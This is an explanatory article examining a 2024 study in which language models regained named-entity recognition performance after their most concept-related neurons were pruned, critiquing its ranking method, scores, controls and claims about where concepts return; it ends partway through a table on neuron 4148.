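# Neuroplasticity in language models: how pruned concepts are relearned

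## Concepts, neurons and the hope of deleting them

A language model is a neural network that learns from text, and researchers who want to make one safer sometimes try to delete part of what it has learned. One method is pruning, which means finding the neurons that respond most to a concept, such as the names of places, and setting their weights to zero. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned three small models and then trained them further on the same task, and the models regained most of the lost performance. They called this recovery neuroplasticity, a word neuroscientists use for the brain's capacity to reorganise itself, and concluded that pruning may not remove a concept permanently. Whether that conclusion follows depends largely on what it means for a neuron to hold a concept and on what a recovered score measures.

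### The model and the task

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every token's list with a new one that includes more information from the surrounding sentence. Lo and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one position in such a list. A neuron's activation is the number at that position when the model processes a given token. DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT and one of the three models in the experiment, outputs 768 numbers per token at each of its six layers. With the starting list, which counts as layer 0, that makes 5,376 neurons.

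The weights are the numbers a layer uses in its computation, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning means training a general model further on labelled examples of one task. An epoch is one full pass over those examples.

The task is named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and classifying what each one refers to. Lo and colleagues used the data described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder. The English part consists of Reuters news stories in which annotators marked people, places, organisations and a mixed fourth class that includes adjectives such as "Italian". Its training set has 14,987 sentences containing 7,140 place names, and a model processes each sentence once per epoch.

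One of their sentences runs "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". It has three names: an organisation, a person and a place. Suppose a model labels "U.N." as an organisation and "official Ekeus" as a person, and misses Baghdad. The first label is right. The second is wrong, because only an exact match counts. Precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, is 1/2. Recall, the share of the real names that it found, is 1/3. The F1 score combines the two:

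F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1, and the best system in the original 2003 competition reached 0.888 on English. F1 measures only whether a model assigns the right labels to the right words, so a model with a low score might still contain a lot of information about places.

### Concept neurons and polysemantic neurons

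Lo and colleagues define a concept neuron as one that activates strongly on tokens associated with the concept. In practice they rank all the neurons by a simple difference. For places, the score of a neuron is

| average activation on place names − average activation on all other tokens |

and the concept neurons are those at the top of the list. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.8. So does a neuron that averages 0.1 on place names and 0.9 elsewhere, since the vertical bars discard the sign. The ranking picks out neurons whose activity varies with the concept, whether or not the model's answers depend on them.

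Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that their activation varies with several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues worked out on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network that has more concepts to store than neurons can give each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of activations across many neurons, but this causes some interference between concepts.

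A two-neuron example shows how this affects pruning. Suppose a model represents a place name with 0.6 on neuron A and 0.8 on neuron B, and a date with 0.8 on A and −0.6 on B. The two patterns are orthogonal, so later layers can separate them cleanly. B's activation differs far more between places and dates than A's does, so the ranking puts B first. Pruning B sets it to zero, but a place name still produces 0.6 on A, and a date produces 0.8. Part of the place signal survives, the date signal is also weakened, and the two now differ only in strength. Further training could adjust the later layers to use what remains of the place signal instead of rebuilding the concept from nothing.

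According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), polysemanticity remains pervasive in the most advanced models. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared pairs of sentences in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two uses of one word with different meanings, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money, shared more neuron activity than two different words with the same meaning. Some neurons that seem to mix two concepts may therefore be responding only to a word's form. This caution is relevant to place names such as "Washington", which is a city, a state and a surname.

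A concept spread over many neurons is difficult to remove, as experiments on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 illustrate. For *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), researchers switched off all 14 neurons they had identified with dogs, but the model could still draw dogs. Switching off 23 neurons for Van Gogh removed the painter's style but also disturbed pictures of unrelated things.

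The effect of removing one neuron varies. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons tied to the pattern "an" plus a vowel. After the researchers isolated the group by switching off nearly all comparable neurons in the same layers, removing its strongest member barely changed the model's prediction. Removing two members changed the prediction by 0.65, measured by KL divergence, and removing three changed it by 2.20. In another group, which copies text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

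### Why researchers prune

Engineers first pruned networks to make them smaller, and so removed whatever contributed least. Pruning as a form of editing reverses the aim and removes what contributes most to one unwanted ability. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call their version selective pruning. It needs a small "forget" dataset that exemplifies the ability and a "retain" dataset for everything else. Each neuron gets the score

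importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε)

where importance is usually the average size of the activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They zero the weights into and out of the highest-scoring neurons, 2 per cent of them at a time, and recompute the scores after every cut, because a backup part of the model sometimes takes over.

The method needs no training, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. In the largest model they tried from Meta's OPT family, which has 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that lowered accuracy at predicting computer code by about 80 per cent lowered accuracy on general text by about 20 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from ordinary prose, which suggests that similar skills share neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots also define neurons differently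 from Lo and colleagues, who count each position in the lists of values that pass between layers as a neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots left those lists alone and pruned values inside a layer, because they thought single positions in the lists were probably the wrong level of detail for most tasks.

Besides requiring little compute, pruning seems to show where an ability is located. If removing some neurons damages one ability and spares the rest, a natural inference is that the ability was located in those neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes tests on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, supports this inference. Removing the neurons specialised for a domain reduced accuracy in that domain by 2.6 to 12.9 times as much as removing neurons specialised for other domains. However, the ratio shrank as the share of neurons removed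 rose from the top 0.05 per cent to the top 5 per cent, which is still far below the half that Lo and colleagues removed.

Neuron pruning is currently used to reduce social bias. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) feed a model pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job, and score each neuron by how much its activation differs between the two. In four tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, they zeroed 5 or 20 of 131,072 neurons, and the model kept 99.49 per cent of its general performance on average. Removing the top five neurons for religion lowered one measure of religious bias from 5.33 to 3.67 per cent, but removing 40 raised it to 6.67 per cent. Martra and colleagues attribute this to their score, which ignores sign and so mixes neurons that push towards a stereotype with neurons that push against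 it. The ranking that Lo and colleagues use also ignores sign.

When Martra and colleagues removed only the top neuron for religion, the model's overall bias scores changed by about a tenth of a point. They infer that the rest of the circuit compensates, but it may also be that one neuron in 131,072 does very little. On the religion questions, where the effect should have been largest, one of the two bias scores did rise by a full point.

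Pruning also does more damage than some alternatives. *FORGE* (2026) compared two ways of reducing bias in GPT-2, pruning attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and making a targeted edit to the weights. Pruning cut measured bias by 73.9 per cent and worsened the model's general text prediction by 19.2 per cent, while the edit cut bias by 94.1 per cent and worsened prediction by 3.1 per cent.

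### What neuroplasticity means

The pruning results above describe models immediately after pruning. Lo and colleagues asked what happens when training continues. They use "neuroplasticity" to mean a model's capacity to regain its representation of a concept after losing the neurons that held it. They take the concept to have returned once the retrained model regains its original performance. Chhabra et al. (2024), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, extend the term to models with no pruned neurons. They fine-tuned a model on corrupted data, then retrained it on clean data, and saw the original mechanisms form again.

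Self-repair, unlike relearning, needs no training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. While the model ran, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer immediately contributed more to the original answer, making up part of the loss, though no weights had changed. The model had also been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have prepared it for such damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also use "self-repair" to mean compensation after damage. They distinguish it from the partial cancelling between neighbouring layers that they found in undamaged models from five of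 seven families. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions.

A score measured right after pruning therefore already includes any self-repair the model can do. Only the gain during retraining could count as neuroplasticity.

"Plasticity" has another sense in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. There it means the general ability to keep learning, which a model can have without ever having lost a neuron. Researchers in that field worry about loss of plasticity, which *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a progressive decline in a network's capacity to learn new information.

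The nearest precedent for the 2024 experiment comes from image recognition. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed filters, the rough counterpart of neurons in an image network, and compared pruning to brain damage and fine-tuning to the treatment that follows. Their main network, VGG-16, classified 69.9 per cent of test images correctly. In one set-up, they removed a random half of the filters from most of its layers, and fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 68 per cent. Choosing filters at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, and with a tenth of the training data nearly all the pruned networks peaked after two epochs. However, Mittal and colleagues thought recovery was almost impossible after the loss of 90 per cent of the filters.

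In that study, a network built with half the filters and trained from scratch reached only 61.9 per cent, well short of a full-sized network pruned to the same dimensions and then fine-tuned. The surviving filters had evidently kept something that helped, which bears directly on what "relearning" means.

Pruning filters at random doesn't show whether the removed filters held anything special. Lo and colleagues instead removed the neurons that ranked highest for a chosen concept, then looked for where in the model the concept had returned.

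### The argument in four premises

Their case can be set out as follows.

1. The neurons at the top of the ranking carry the concept.
2. Pruning those neurons removes the concept from the model.
3. When the scores recover during retraining, the model has relearned the concept.
4. The concept has returned in other neurons, which already held similar concepts.

Therefore pruning does not remove a concept durably.

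For the first two premises, Lo and colleagues rely mainly on the fall in scores after pruning, which they say verifies that they removed the neurons most important to the task. A large fall does show that those neurons mattered, but part of the concept could have remained elsewhere, as the example of neurons A and B shows. If it did, "relearned" in the third premise is too strong, because retraining may have reconnected what was still there. The practical warning would still hold, because pruning would not have durably removed the concept.

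The third premise has another weakness. The retraining data contain thousands of labelled place names, so a model could regain its score by using only the labels to learn the task from scratch. A high final score therefore doesn't show whether the model used anything it had kept after pruning.

The fourth premise explains how the recovery happens, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Lo and colleagues became more careful about a related point between versions of their paper. In the January 2024 preprint, they wrote that the findings demonstrate that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons. In the abstract of the conference version, published that August, they used "suggests" instead and added "for named entity recognition tasks" to the claim about relearning.

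## Removing a concept and getting it back: the experiment and its scores

### The procedure

Lo and colleagues started from three models that other groups had already trained on general text. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), and DistilGPT2 has 82 million. The third is GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, which they list as having 1.5 billion. The largest version of GPT-2 is that size, but it has 48 layers, and their results cover layers 0 to 12. That range matches the smallest version, which has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, with the starting list counted as layer 0. The model downloaded under the plain name "gpt2" also has 12 layers, each with 768 neurons, according to the sample settings of UnitTestStudio's *LLM Unlearning*, an independent tool for pruning and retraining.

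The discrepancy matters because Lo and colleagues give the similar results from DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 as one reason to expect their findings to generalise. DistilGPT2 is a compressed copy of the smallest GPT-2. If they used that version of GPT-2, they compared two closely related models, and the similar results are little evidence about larger models.

The researchers fine-tuned each model for three epochs on the CoNLL-2003 news sentences, eight sentences at a time, or about 1,870 weight updates per epoch. They then ranked the neurons, zeroed the top half and retrained what was left on the same data for up to eight more epochs, recording scores every two epochs. The cycle took about an hour on one graphics card.

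To rank neurons, one needs text in which every token carries a concept label. Lo and colleagues took 5,000 lines from BERT ConceptNet, a collection with 219 such labels, and reduced the labels to two, "place" and everything else. The ranking formula is

r(z) = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over every label z′ other than z

where z is the concept and q(z) is the list of all the neurons' average activations on tokens with label z. Suppose a model has two neurons. One averages 0.7 on places and 0.2 on other tokens, and its neighbour averages −0.5 on places and 0.4 on other tokens. Then

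q(place) = (0.7, −0.5)

q(other) = (0.2, 0.4)

r(place) = (|0.7 − 0.2|, |−0.5 − 0.4|) = (0.5, 0.9)

The neighbour ranks higher, although its activation drops on place names. With only two labels, r(other) equals r(place), so the list of place neurons is also the list of neurons for everything that is not a place. The formula also ignores how much a neuron's activation varies in general, so one that swings between −20 and 20 could outrank both of these with a difference of 1, which means very little for a neuron with that range.

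As a check, they also ranked neurons with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect the concept from the activations and whose largest weights mark the concept neurons. The results differed by less than 1 per cent. This agreement supports the formula, but neither method tests whether the model uses a neuron, and small differences in order hardly matter when the cut removes half of all neurons. They analysed single neurons with NeuroX, the open-source toolkit that Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023) present in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*.

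Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask that holds 0 for the chosen neurons and 1 for the rest. In DistilBERT, this removed 2,688 of 5,376 neurons. Lo and colleagues set no minimum for how strongly a neuron had to respond to places, so the pruned neurons included some from the middle of the ranking.

Their preprint leaves open whether the mask was still applied during retraining. Without it, training can change the zeroed weights. At their learning rate of 0.00002, one step changes a weight by roughly that much at most, so over the 3,750 or so steps of two epochs a weight could change by several hundredths, which is about the size of a typical weight in such a model. They write that the concept moved to "remaining neurons", which implies that the pruned ones stayed inactive. However, the similarity comparison in their pseudocode covers only neurons from the pruned set, which makes sense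 only if those neurons could become active again. If they could, part of the recovery may have taken place in the pruned neurons themselves.

### The scores

The table gives the F1 scores that Lo and colleagues report. An asterisk marks a single run, and the other rows are means of three runs. The researchers give no F1 scores for GPT-2, only measurements of its neurons.

| Model and pruned neurons | Names scored | Before | Pruned | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs | 8 epochs |
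|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, places | all | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT, places* | places | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| DistilBERT, people* | all | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| DistilBERT, people* | people | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| DistilGPT2, places | all | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
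| DistilGPT2, random half | all | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.436 | 0.453 |

Pruning the place neurons lowered DistilBERT's F1 score by 0.903. Two epochs of retraining restored 0.881, or 98 per cent of the loss. The next six epochs added only 0.013, and the model finished 0.009 below its score before pruning. On place names alone, it also regained 98 per cent of the loss within two epochs. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the neurons for people's names, the score for those names fell and recovered in nearly the same way.

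Lo and colleagues got a much weaker result in a further test. They pruned the half of DistilBERT's neurons that ranked highest for three narrow concepts (origins in the United States, Mexico and Canada), then looked for the return of the broader concept of North America. CoNLL-2003 has no such category, so they could not use F1 and instead used concept saliency, a neuron's position in the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Average saliency ended between 0.45 and 0.65 in most layers, and they describe the recovery as not significant. Saliency averages 0.5 over a whole model for any concept, so there is little sign in these figures that the concept returned.

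One possible reason is that nothing in the retraining data requires a model to tell Canada from Peru. The labels taught places and people, and those concepts came back, while North America hardly recovered without labels to teach it. This pattern would fit the view that the labels caused most of the recovery, although one test with a different measure is weak evidence.

### What the pruning removed

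The collapse of DistilBERT's scores shows that the pruned neurons mattered for recognising names, but not that they were specific to places. Places make up about 30 per cent of the names in the CoNLL-2003 evaluation sets. If pruning had removed only DistilBERT's ability to find places, its recall would have fallen from 0.94 to about 0.65 and its precision would have barely changed, giving an overall F1 of about 0.76 instead of the actual 0.034.

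After pruning, the recall behind that score was 0.147 and the precision was 0.019. The model labelled about 15 of every 100 real names correctly, but its precision implies that it gave nearly 800 labels for every 100 names. The evaluation texts contain one name for every eight or nine tokens, so the model was treating roughly nine tokens in ten as names. A program that gave every word the same label could do about as well, since it would be right on every one-word name of that class. The pruned DistilBERT could no longer tell names from ordinary words, and its trouble with places was part of that general breakdown.

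A breakdown like this may leave a lot of information intact. The last step of the model turns the 768 numbers from the final layer into a label. The layer-by-layer figures in the preprint suggest that pruning set about 590 of those numbers to zero. (The percentages for the layers add up to 100, so they appear to be each layer's share of the pruned neurons.) The last step had been trained on input without those zeros. Retraining could have repaired much of the damage by adjusting that step to its new input, in which case the information about places had survived the pruning.

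The cut for people's names caused almost the same collapse, to an overall F1 of 0.037. This is unsurprising, because the two cuts must have removed many of the same neurons. The top halves of two unrelated rankings of 5,376 neurons would share about 1,344 neurons by chance, and rankings for two kinds of name are probably related. The ranking has no term that protects other abilities, unlike the score that Pochinkov and Schoots used.

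DistilGPT2 has the opposite problem, because it kept 89 per cent of its score after losing half its neurons and so had little to relearn. It was also poor at the task from the start, with less than half the F1 score of the best system in the 2003 competition. Lo and colleagues attribute this to its design, which they consider less suited to such tasks. A GPT-type model reads from left to right, so it has to label "Ekeus" in "Ekeus heads for Baghdad" before it reaches "heads".

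### The random-pruning baseline

Lo and colleagues also pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons to test whether the effects depended on which neurons were removed. Random pruning lowered F1 by 0.224, from 0.443 to 0.219, more than four times the 0.049 drop from concept pruning. If the ranking picks out the neurons that matter most for names, random pruning should have done less harm.

They write that this "aligns with expectations", because random neurons "likely do not capture coherent concepts critical for NER" (named entity recognition). That might explain a difference in recovery, but it cannot explain the larger drop, because removing neurons that are not critical to a task should damage the task less. A random half of the neurons includes, on average, half of the top-ranked ones, so in DistilGPT2 the random cut spared about 1,344 top-ranked neurons and removed the same number of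 low-ranked ones instead. This made the damage much worse, so the low-ranked neurons must have been doing something necessary for NER.

Their position in the model may explain this. According to the preprint's figures, at most 1 per cent of the top-ranked neurons in the base DistilGPT2 were in layer 0, the starting list, so the concept cut would have removed no more than about 27 of that layer's 768 positions. A random cut would remove about 384. Each layer in these models adds its own output to the list it receives, so a gap in the starting list affects every layer above it. DistilBERT fits this explanation, since about 12 per cent of its top-ranked neurons, or some 330, were in layer 0, and its scores collapsed. If so, the size of the drop depends more on how much of the starting list a cut removes than on how closely the removed neurons are tied to places. A random cut of DistilBERT would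 have helped test this, but Lo and colleagues report none.

They also describe recovery after random pruning as slower, and infer that rapid plasticity is specific to the loss of concept neurons. Recovery was slower relative to the original score. After two epochs, the randomly pruned model had regained half of what it lost, while the concept-pruned model had already passed its original score. But the randomly pruned model had lost much more, and it gained more over those two epochs, 0.111 compared with 0.069 for the concept-pruned model. Both models eventually finished above their original scores.

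### Relearned or taught again

Both pruned versions of DistilGPT2 ended up better than the intact model, which is odd if retraining only restores what pruning removed. Lo and colleagues suggest that neuroplasticity might improve performance. A simpler possibility is that the intact model had not finished learning. It had trained for three epochs, while the pruned models had trained for eleven in total by the end. The concept-pruned model's F1 was still rising at each measurement.

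No unpruned model received the same eight extra epochs, so the scores don't show whether the extra training explains DistilGPT2's gain. If an intact DistilGPT2 would have reached 0.55 with that training, the pruned model's 0.507 would leave it 0.043 behind, almost as far as the 0.049 it trailed by just after pruning, and retraining would have repaired hardly any of the damage. If the intact model had stayed at 0.434, the gain would need another explanation. This is less of a problem for DistilBERT, because its intact version already scored 0.937 and had little room to improve.

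A larger problem with calling the recovery relearning is that the retraining data still carried all 7,140 place labels. In two epochs, the pruned model went through 14,280 examples of the concept it was supposed to have lost, two-thirds of the number it received when it first learned the task. Lo and colleagues give no scores from partway through the first fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the model learned faster the second time. If an intact DistilBERT also reaches about 0.9 within its first two epochs, the pruned model recovered only as fast as such models normally learn this task.

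Experimenters could separate leftover knowledge from fresh learning by retraining the model on sentences that contain no places. UnitTestStudio built its tool to work this way. The tool's sample settings prune 20 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2, and its retraining instructions include a script that removes every sentence containing the concept. For name recognition, the experimenters would have to remove the whole sentence, because deleting only the label would teach the model that Baghdad, for example, is not a name. Even then, a model retrained without the place label would learn not to use it. The experimenters would therefore also need to freeze the retrained network and fit a new final step to a small number of labelled places. If that step then recognised many places it had not been fitted to, the frozen network must still have contained information that distinguishes places from other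 words.

The other control is an equally small model that never knew the concept, trained on the same labels for the same number of epochs. The pruned model's lead over it would measure what survived the pruning. One way to build this control with little compute is to keep the pruned network's shape and replace the surviving weights with random ones, much as Mittal and colleagues did when they trained a half-sized image network from scratch. But this erases the model's knowledge of English as well as of place names, so the pruned model's lead could come from general knowledge of the language. A model trained on general text without place names would be a fairer comparison, but training it takes far more compute. Researchers have since built models that never learned the removed material to study other kinds of removal. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes one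 that learned the material slowly, while a model with hidden remnants of it recovered quickly.

The pruned DistilBERT very likely used something it had kept, because 14,987 sentences are far too few to learn English from nothing. What it kept may not have been specific to places. A model that still encodes the pattern that a destination usually follows "heads for" can rely largely on that pattern to identify "Baghdad" as a place after training on a few thousand labelled examples, whether or not its old representation of places survived.

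## Where the concept returned: layers, similar neurons and mixed neurons

The fourth premise of Lo and colleagues' argument is that the pruned concept returned in earlier layers than before, in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts, and that these neurons then held a mixture of old and new concepts. The figures below come from the January 2024 preprint, and the conference version may have corrected some of the tables. The preprint gives percentages for each layer but no counts, so the numbers of surviving neurons are calculated from those percentages.

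### What saliency and similarity measure

Lo and colleagues base a neuron's saliency on its rank. They divide the ranked list into groups of 100 and give every neuron in a group the same score, with the top 100 scoring 1. Because the score depends on rank, it can rise even if the neuron has not changed. For example, if pruning removes the top half of the neurons, a neuron that scored 0.49 remains and now scores near 1, although its response to place names is the same as before.

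A high saliency rank doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds most to places. The researchers also listed the five words that accounted for most of the variation in a neuron's activation, which they call its highest activating tokens. For a neuron with a saliency of 0.810, these included "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian". For one with a saliency of 1.000, they were "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe", even though the researchers describe their most salient neurons as clearly related to location. The two measures can disagree because the ranking compares averages over many tokens, while the list shows only extremes.

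Similarity compares a neuron's top five words before pruning with its top five after retraining. Word2Vec, an older tool for representing meaning, turns each word into a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If w is the average of the five vectors before pruning and w′ the average afterwards, then

similarity = (w · w′) / (|w| × |w′|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Lo and colleagues treat a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship between the old concept and the new one.

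That threshold is easy to pass. Suppose all the word vectors have length 1 and those of unrelated words are at right angles. If three of a neuron's five words stay the same and the other two are replaced by unrelated ones, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The neuron counts as having moved to a similar concept, though all the similarity comes from the words that stayed.

### Earlier layers

The evidence for a move to earlier layers is clearest in DistilBERT. Lo and colleagues call a neuron salient if its saliency is above 0.5. Before pruning, the last layer held 22.08 per cent of the salient neurons, more than any other layer. After retraining, it held 8.98 per cent, and layer 4 had the largest share, up from 13.51 to 20.11 per cent. They also sampled four neurons from each layer of the retrained model and found words such as "Durham" and "Quincy" in layers 3 and 4. They give no matching sample from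 the original model, so it isn't clear whether these words were new to those layers.

These percentages appear to be shares of all the salient neurons in the model. If so, a layer's share depends partly on how many neurons it has left. Pruning removed neurons unevenly across the layers, and the last layer had only 6.5 per cent of the surviving neurons. The table lists the reported shares beside counts recalculated on the assumption that the salient neurons after retraining were the top half of the surviving neurons.

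| DistilBERT layer | Share of salient neurons before (%) | Share after (%) | Neurons left, of 768 | Salient before, % of layer | Salient after, % of neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.28 | 8.98 | 438 | 43 | 28 |
| 1 | 11.36 | 13.47 | 463 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 10.35 | 16.25 | 490 | 36 | 45 |
| 3 | 11.41 | 16.25 | 461 | 40 | 47 |
| 4 | 13.51 | 20.11 | 405 | 47 | 67 |
| 5 | 19.01 | 15.98 | 257 | 67 | 84 |
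| 6 | 22.08 | 8.98 | 175 | 77 | 69 |

On this reading, pruning itself accounts for most of the last layer's fall. About 77 per cent of its neurons were salient before, and 69 per cent of the remaining neurons were salient afterwards. The concept still moved somewhat, as layers 4 and 5 both gained while layer 6 fell slightly. But the last three layers still had the highest density of place-sensitive neurons, so the concept shifted by a layer or two at most.

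The researchers, however, write that they had already normalised the percentages by the number of unpruned neurons in each layer. If so, the correction in the last column is unnecessary, and the last layer did become one of the two least sensitive to places. That is hard to reconcile with their report that average saliency stayed highest in layers 5 and 6. Treating the percentages as plain shares removes the conflict, but the preprint doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

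Even the smaller shift may not involve relearning. The neurons that count as salient after the top half is pruned could be those that ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles from the top beforehand. If many of these were in layers 4 and 5, the same pattern would appear without retraining. Results for the model just after pruning would distinguish the two explanations, but the layer tables include only the original and retrained models.

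The preprint gives two very different figures for the share of salient neurons in the last layer of the intact DistilGPT2. In one table, the share falls from 25.8 to 7.8 per cent, a larger drop than in DistilBERT. In the table for the random-pruning test, the intact model's share is only 7.0 per cent. The two intact models came from separate fine-tuning runs, but that should not make a difference of this size.

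The "before" and "after" columns of the first table have probably been swapped. The "before" percentages are all exact multiples of 1/1,300 and the "after" percentages are all exact multiples of 1/2,700, so the columns must be based on 1,300 and 2,700 salient neurons. Half of an intact DistilGPT2 is 2,688 neurons, and half of what pruning leaves is 1,344, so with groups of 100 the counts should be about 2,700 before and 1,300 after. The random-pruning table has exactly those counts in that order. As printed, the first table would give the retrained model more salient neurons than the 2,688 that survived pruning. The captions also conflict. One describes a dramatic fall for layer 6, but the caption to a chart of the same experiment describes a rise in layers 5 and 6.

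With the columns exchanged, the last layer's share rose from 7.8 to 25.8 per cent, which contradicts the claim that the concept moved to earlier layers. Random pruning produced nearly the same change, from 7.0 to 28.3 per cent. Lo and colleagues write that the concept spread differently after random pruning, with less of it in the early and middle layers. Exchanging the columns removes much of that difference, although layer 1 still kept its share after concept pruning and lost more than half of it after random pruning.

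Random pruning removes about half of every layer, so the last layer's gain in that test cannot come from uneven pruning across layers. It may come from further training on the labels, since the last layer feeds directly into the step that assigns them. Here too, the cause is uncertain because there was no unpruned control.

GPT-2's last layer also gained, with its share of the highly ranked neurons rising from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent, the largest of any layer after retraining. The shares of the layers just before it fell, with layer 11 dropping from 11.4 to 7.7 per cent, and the researchers describe the resulting spread as approximately even. But layer 11 had only about 4 per cent of the neurons that survived pruning, so its remaining neurons were still unusually sensitive to places. GPT-2 models rescale the final layer's output and the ranking doesn't correct for scale, which may be why so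 few of that layer's neurons ranked highly at first.

These figures do not show which layers the recovery depends on. Exchanging layers between models can test this, and Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) did so in *Lost but not erased*, using speech recognisers of 109 million parameters. They trained models on German, then on French. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about the level the German output stage reached on scrambled input. When trained on German again, the models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had learned English before French.

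The researchers then swapped blocks of layers between models with and without the early German. Swapping the four earliest layers of the encoder, the part that processes the sound, reduced the advantage most. The researchers had already found traces of German in those layers at the end of the French training, so it had not moved there during relearning. A concept that appears in early layers after retraining may likewise have been there throughout. Speech models that lose a language through further training are only loosely comparable to pruned text models, but the claim about earlier layers needs a test like this layer swap.

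### Similar neurons

As evidence that the concept returned in neurons with similar meanings, Lo and colleagues plotted each neuron's saliency against its similarity after eight epochs. In DistilBERT, most points lie above 0.5 on both measures, whether the pruned neurons were those for places or those for people. But for places the standard deviations are about 0.2 on each measure, and the researchers write that "we must be cautious of drawing definite links".

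Neurons that barely changed could produce the same cluster. An unpruned neuron that keeps its top words has a similarity near 1. If it ranked just below the pruning cutoff, its saliency is now high as well, so it appears in the same part of the plot as a neuron that was "primed" to relearn the concept. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 on similarity whatever their saliency, so similarity doesn't distinguish the neurons that acquired the concept from the ones that didn't.

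Some neurons clearly changed, and most of these had not previously responded to anything like places. The preprint lists the five most salient neurons after two epochs of retraining. The top words for one changed from "Workers", "BioDefense" and "Regenerative" to "Buckinghamshire", "Manitoba" and "Middlesex". For another, they changed from "M20", "Nafta" and "WTO" to "Ghana", "Normandy" and "Troy". A third responded to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson" before it responded to "Congo" and "Delhi". This is a better example of similarity, since surnames and place names are both names.

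These five neurons are good evidence that retraining changed what some neurons respond to, and stronger evidence of relearning than the plots. But they count against the rest of the premise. The researchers number neurons through the whole model, with 768 to a layer, which puts four of the five in the last layer.

The results for people's names are also awkward. After eight epochs, the average similarity in each layer of DistilBERT was

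| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.925 | 0.557 | 0.444 | 0.344 | 0.209 | 0.107 | 0.043 |

Average saliency moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.759 in layer 3 to 0.797 in layers 4 and 5 and 0.872 in layer 6. So the layers that responded most to people's names were the ones whose neurons had changed most in meaning. Saliency and similarity could still be linked among the neurons within a layer. But an average similarity of 0.043 in the most salient layer is hard to reconcile with a plot in which most of the neurons that regained the concept have similarity scores above 0.5.

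The researchers' pseudocode compares only pruned neurons. If the plots follow it, a high score means that a pruned neuron recovered its old words. This would mean that the concept returned to its former neurons, not that it moved to neighbours with similar meanings.

### Mixed neurons

The last part of the premise is that the neurons became polysemantic, representing both the returning concept and their earlier ones. The main example is neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT, whose top five words were as follows.

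| Stage | Top five words, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
| 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

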